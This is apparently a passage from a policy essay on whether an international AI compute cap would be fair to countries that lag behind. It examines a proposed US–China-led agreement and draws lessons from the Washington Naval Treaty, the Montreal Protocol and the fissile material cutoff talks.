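China has not raised Pakistan's objection against a compute cap. Whether it would have good reason to depends partly on US export controls. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members would have a "presumption of approval", so if China joined, it could buy chips that the United States now denies it. This would answer a grievance much like Pakistan's about the nuclear suppliers' waiver for India. A cap that left the controls in place would be much harder for China to accept, even though China would be adding chips more slowly than the United States with or without the cap.

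### Companies and countries behind the leaders

European reactions were blunter. IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, could see why those in the lead would want to stay first by making everyone behind them slow down. That is almost exactly Pakistan's argument, though Lescure was responding to company executives, not a proposed treaty. Mistral, the French AI developer, accused some established companies of using the moment to entrench themselves. Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, warned that an arbitrary threshold separating large laboratories from newcomers would damage open innovation. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports similar criticism in the United States.

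Whether these complaints are fair depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, Mistral gets a chance to catch up. Altman said that OpenAI's own slowdown had hurt its ability to compete, according to Kanchwala. Lescure's complaint is fair if the rule binds everyone, or if complying costs about the same whatever a company's size. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while later entrants would struggle.

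Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, newcomers would have more reason to complain about the older, larger models that the leaders kept. The leaders also have a reason to buy computing before any limit on chips arrives. Switzerland had a similar fear about fissile material, that governments would stockpile it before a cutoff. Global Times lists commitments by Anthropic that include $35 billion to Lambda and $45 billion to Nscale, both cloud companies, and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. Ordinary demand for Anthropic's models could also explain these purchases, but they would give the company a larger stock of computing if a cap on new chips followed.

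Some American politicians fear the opposite outcome. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The same moratorium cannot leave each country behind the other. Johnson's fear makes sense if China ignores the moratorium, and China's suspicion does if the United States keeps its chip controls.

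The objection from countries with very few chips is inferred from what a cap would do; their governments are not known to have made it. China has appealed to the general principle. Its foreign ministry said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

These countries would have a weak security argument, because the leaders are already adding computing power much faster, but their fairness argument would be stronger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that had never trained a large model would need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized one, while American companies kept models far above the limit. India and Pakistan would be on the same side, since neither would have a seat on the agreement's initial governing council.

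### Who could stop an agreement

Pakistan can block the fissile material talks because the Conference on Disarmament needs the consent of all 65 members. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with an executive council made up of only the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every active decision, and either could veto the technical body.

China is therefore the only potential objector that could stop this agreement. If any other government in Pakistan's position refused to join, the talks would continue without it. A country that refused would have trouble buying chips and could also lose access to members' AI models. If it seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Pakistan has faced no comparable penalties for blocking the FMCT, and its reactors have kept running.

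Some outsiders, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, would still have bargaining power because they help make chips. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit states with such leverage. They also estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore need help from other countries with capable developers, and those countries could ask for something in return.

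### What the speed would cost

A small council could act quickly. This agreement could start with two signatures, whereas diplomats have failed for more than 30 years to begin negotiations on the FMCT. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately, and the change would stand for 30 days while the council considered it. That speed would be valuable if better methods were steadily reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

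Other members would give up control over the rules in exchange for this speed. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed, without a wider vote. A member that disliked the new terms could leave only by giving up its large groups of chips. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything.

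The council's rules would also protect its own members. An inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, however, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's 41-member council votes to stop it. The two powers could still check on each other through intelligence and resident inspectors, but third countries would largely have to trust them.

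Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but concede that unequal checks "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". The same concern applies more strongly to the vetoes, which they justify by the two countries' dominance in AI.

Legitimacy matters in practice because the agreement would rely on governments to find small groups of chips within their own borders. A government that thought the rules had been imposed on it could search slowly, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The two powers could reasonably start the agreement and change technical limits quickly without having permanent control over amendments. Members could vote on amendments and on how to divide chip production, and inspections could go ahead unless a large majority objected. These rules would slow decisions and require more bargaining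 over each one. They would also bring the agreement closer to the broad consensus that China says it wants, although Beijing might privately prefer the veto.

### Withdrawing models and cutting chips

Withdrawing every model above the cap would be the most direct way to remove a lead in older models. It would end the advantage of a company with a powerful secret model, but people would lose services they already use. It would also affect countries unevenly, because nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Closed American models would disappear, while open ones, many of them Chinese, would stay in use. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in a spring 2026 report, according to Global Times.

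Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors can watch a company delete a model, but they cannot prove that it kept no copy. A more realistic rule would cover only unreleased models above the cap. Companies would have to declare these models, then either lock them away or share them with the other members. This would keep released models available to the public and address the most worrying part of the leader's advantage, if companies declared all their unreleased models above the cap.

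Reducing the stock of chips would be easier to check. The table shows what the leader and follower in the earlier example could each hold after ten years under different rules. The leader starts with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the follower with 100,000, assuming that 20 percent of chips wear out each year.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replace worn-out chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
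| Both scrap half, then replace | 500,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Both have a ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Only the follower replaces | 107,000 | 100,000 | 207,000 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with the leader at its present level | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Follower adds 90,000 a year, besides replacements | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Equal percentage cuts would leave the ratio at ten to one. A common ceiling would remove the gap at once, but the leader would have to scrap 900,000 chips, which would have cost about $28 billion at 2025 prices. Letting only the follower replace its chips would bring the two sides almost level within a decade without destroying any working chips. The leader would still lose nearly nine tenths of its computing, and the services that ran on it would shrink accordingly. The gap would close more slowly if chips lasted longer.

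A limit on the size of each cluster would be cheaper. If clusters were capped at 50,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on one cluster would take 23 days, instead of about one day on a million chips. But the leader would keep all its chips and could reconnect its clusters if the agreement collapsed.

### Fixed ratios and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited both new warships and existing ones. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), 15 of which were still under construction. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. With a few exceptions, it also stopped the construction of new capital ships for ten years.

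Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defending the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 percent because he believed Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Krepon made the same argument about Pakistan and India. Japan also won two concessions. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

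That compromise lasted 14 years, but many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships and held Japan to about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. This caused a political crisis in Tokyo. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies. When the others refused, it gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty ended in December 1936.

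The ratio was one of several causes. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its military leaders were gaining power at home. But a treaty that put Japan's inferiority in writing was easy for opponents of naval limits to attack, even though an unlimited naval race might have left Japan further behind.

For AI, a ratio of 5:3 would be generous to the side that is behind. If the leader stayed at a million chips, the follower could have six times as many as it has now, and the leader's head start on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from about ten days to less than one. A ratio based on today's holdings would be much harsher than the one Japan rejected. Either ratio could face the same political attack in the country with the smaller number. Negotiators could reduce that risk by scheduling the ratio to change, for instance from 5:3 to 5:4 after a decade, to give the weaker side a reason to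 stay. The leader would then have to accept a shrinking advantage, which its politicians might attack just as fiercely.

The concession Japan won on bases suggests that a country that cannot get equal numbers may instead accept a limit on whatever makes the other side's numbers dangerous. The United States could keep more chips but place some of them in third countries, where other governments could seize or disable them if it broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention this option but do not include it in their draft.

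### Time to catch up and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with inequality differently. It restricted the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had made and used most of these chemicals. The protocol gave a developing country an extra ten years to comply if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year.

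Despite the extra time, India and China stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund, paid for mainly by rich countries, to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999 and end it by 2010. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments another reason to join, and every UN member state eventually did.

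Like a fissile material cutoff, the Montreal Protocol left existing stocks alone, so people could keep their refrigerators and the CFCs inside them. This caused little resentment because those CFCs gave their owners no power over anyone else and substitutes soon did the same job. A store of plutonium or a secret AI model is much more valuable to keep.

A grace period for large training runs would defeat the purpose of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A few more years of CFC production, by contrast, did limited damage, which later cuts could partly offset. A threshold based on use per person would probably exempt China, the second most important country to restrain.

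A grace period for chips would be safer. Countries with little computing could buy chips up to a common ceiling while the leaders were limited to replacements, and inspectors would enforce the same training limits everywhere. This would answer the complaint about catching up more fully than any fixed ratio. But it would also leave more chips available for a banned training run if the agreement failed, and give inspectors more sites to watch. The leaders could limit both problems by reducing their own stocks as the other countries' stocks grew.

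Money might matter as much as time, as it did for India and China. Under the draft, the United States and China would pay to administer the agreement, but there is no fund to help other countries buy computing or pay for inspections. Such a fund would make joining more attractive, although taxpayers in the leading countries would be paying to reduce their own lead.

### Shared computing and an end date

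Members could also share the use of chips without moving them. The draft only permits rentals, but a treaty could guarantee each country a certain number of chip-hours a year, for running models and for training below the cap. It could also guarantee access to models, which the draft lets owners refuse to other members. This would help countries that mainly want AI for medicine, education or industry, and it would cost much less than building a data centre in each of them.

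Guaranteed hours on chips in another country would do less for a government worried about its security, because the host country could switch the chips off in a crisis. IT之家 reports that European companies already complain about depending on American AI providers. Nor would guaranteed hours satisfy critics who object to private control of the technology itself. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that the most advanced AI should go to everyone "in an open and cheap way" and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to provide it. Guaranteed hours would meet only part of that demand.

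An end date would at least keep the leader's advantage from becoming permanent by law. The draft has unlimited duration, although Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in making AI systems follow human intentions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

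An AI cap with a fixed end date could expire before anyone had solved the safety problem. Companies would also prepare for that date by designing large training runs and buying as many chips as the rules allowed, and the side with the most computing power would have the advantage when the cap ended. Regular renewal votes would avoid a fixed end and give the countries that are behind a chance to demand better terms. But if renewal required consensus, as in the treaty Pakistan proposed in 2015, a single member could end the agreement.
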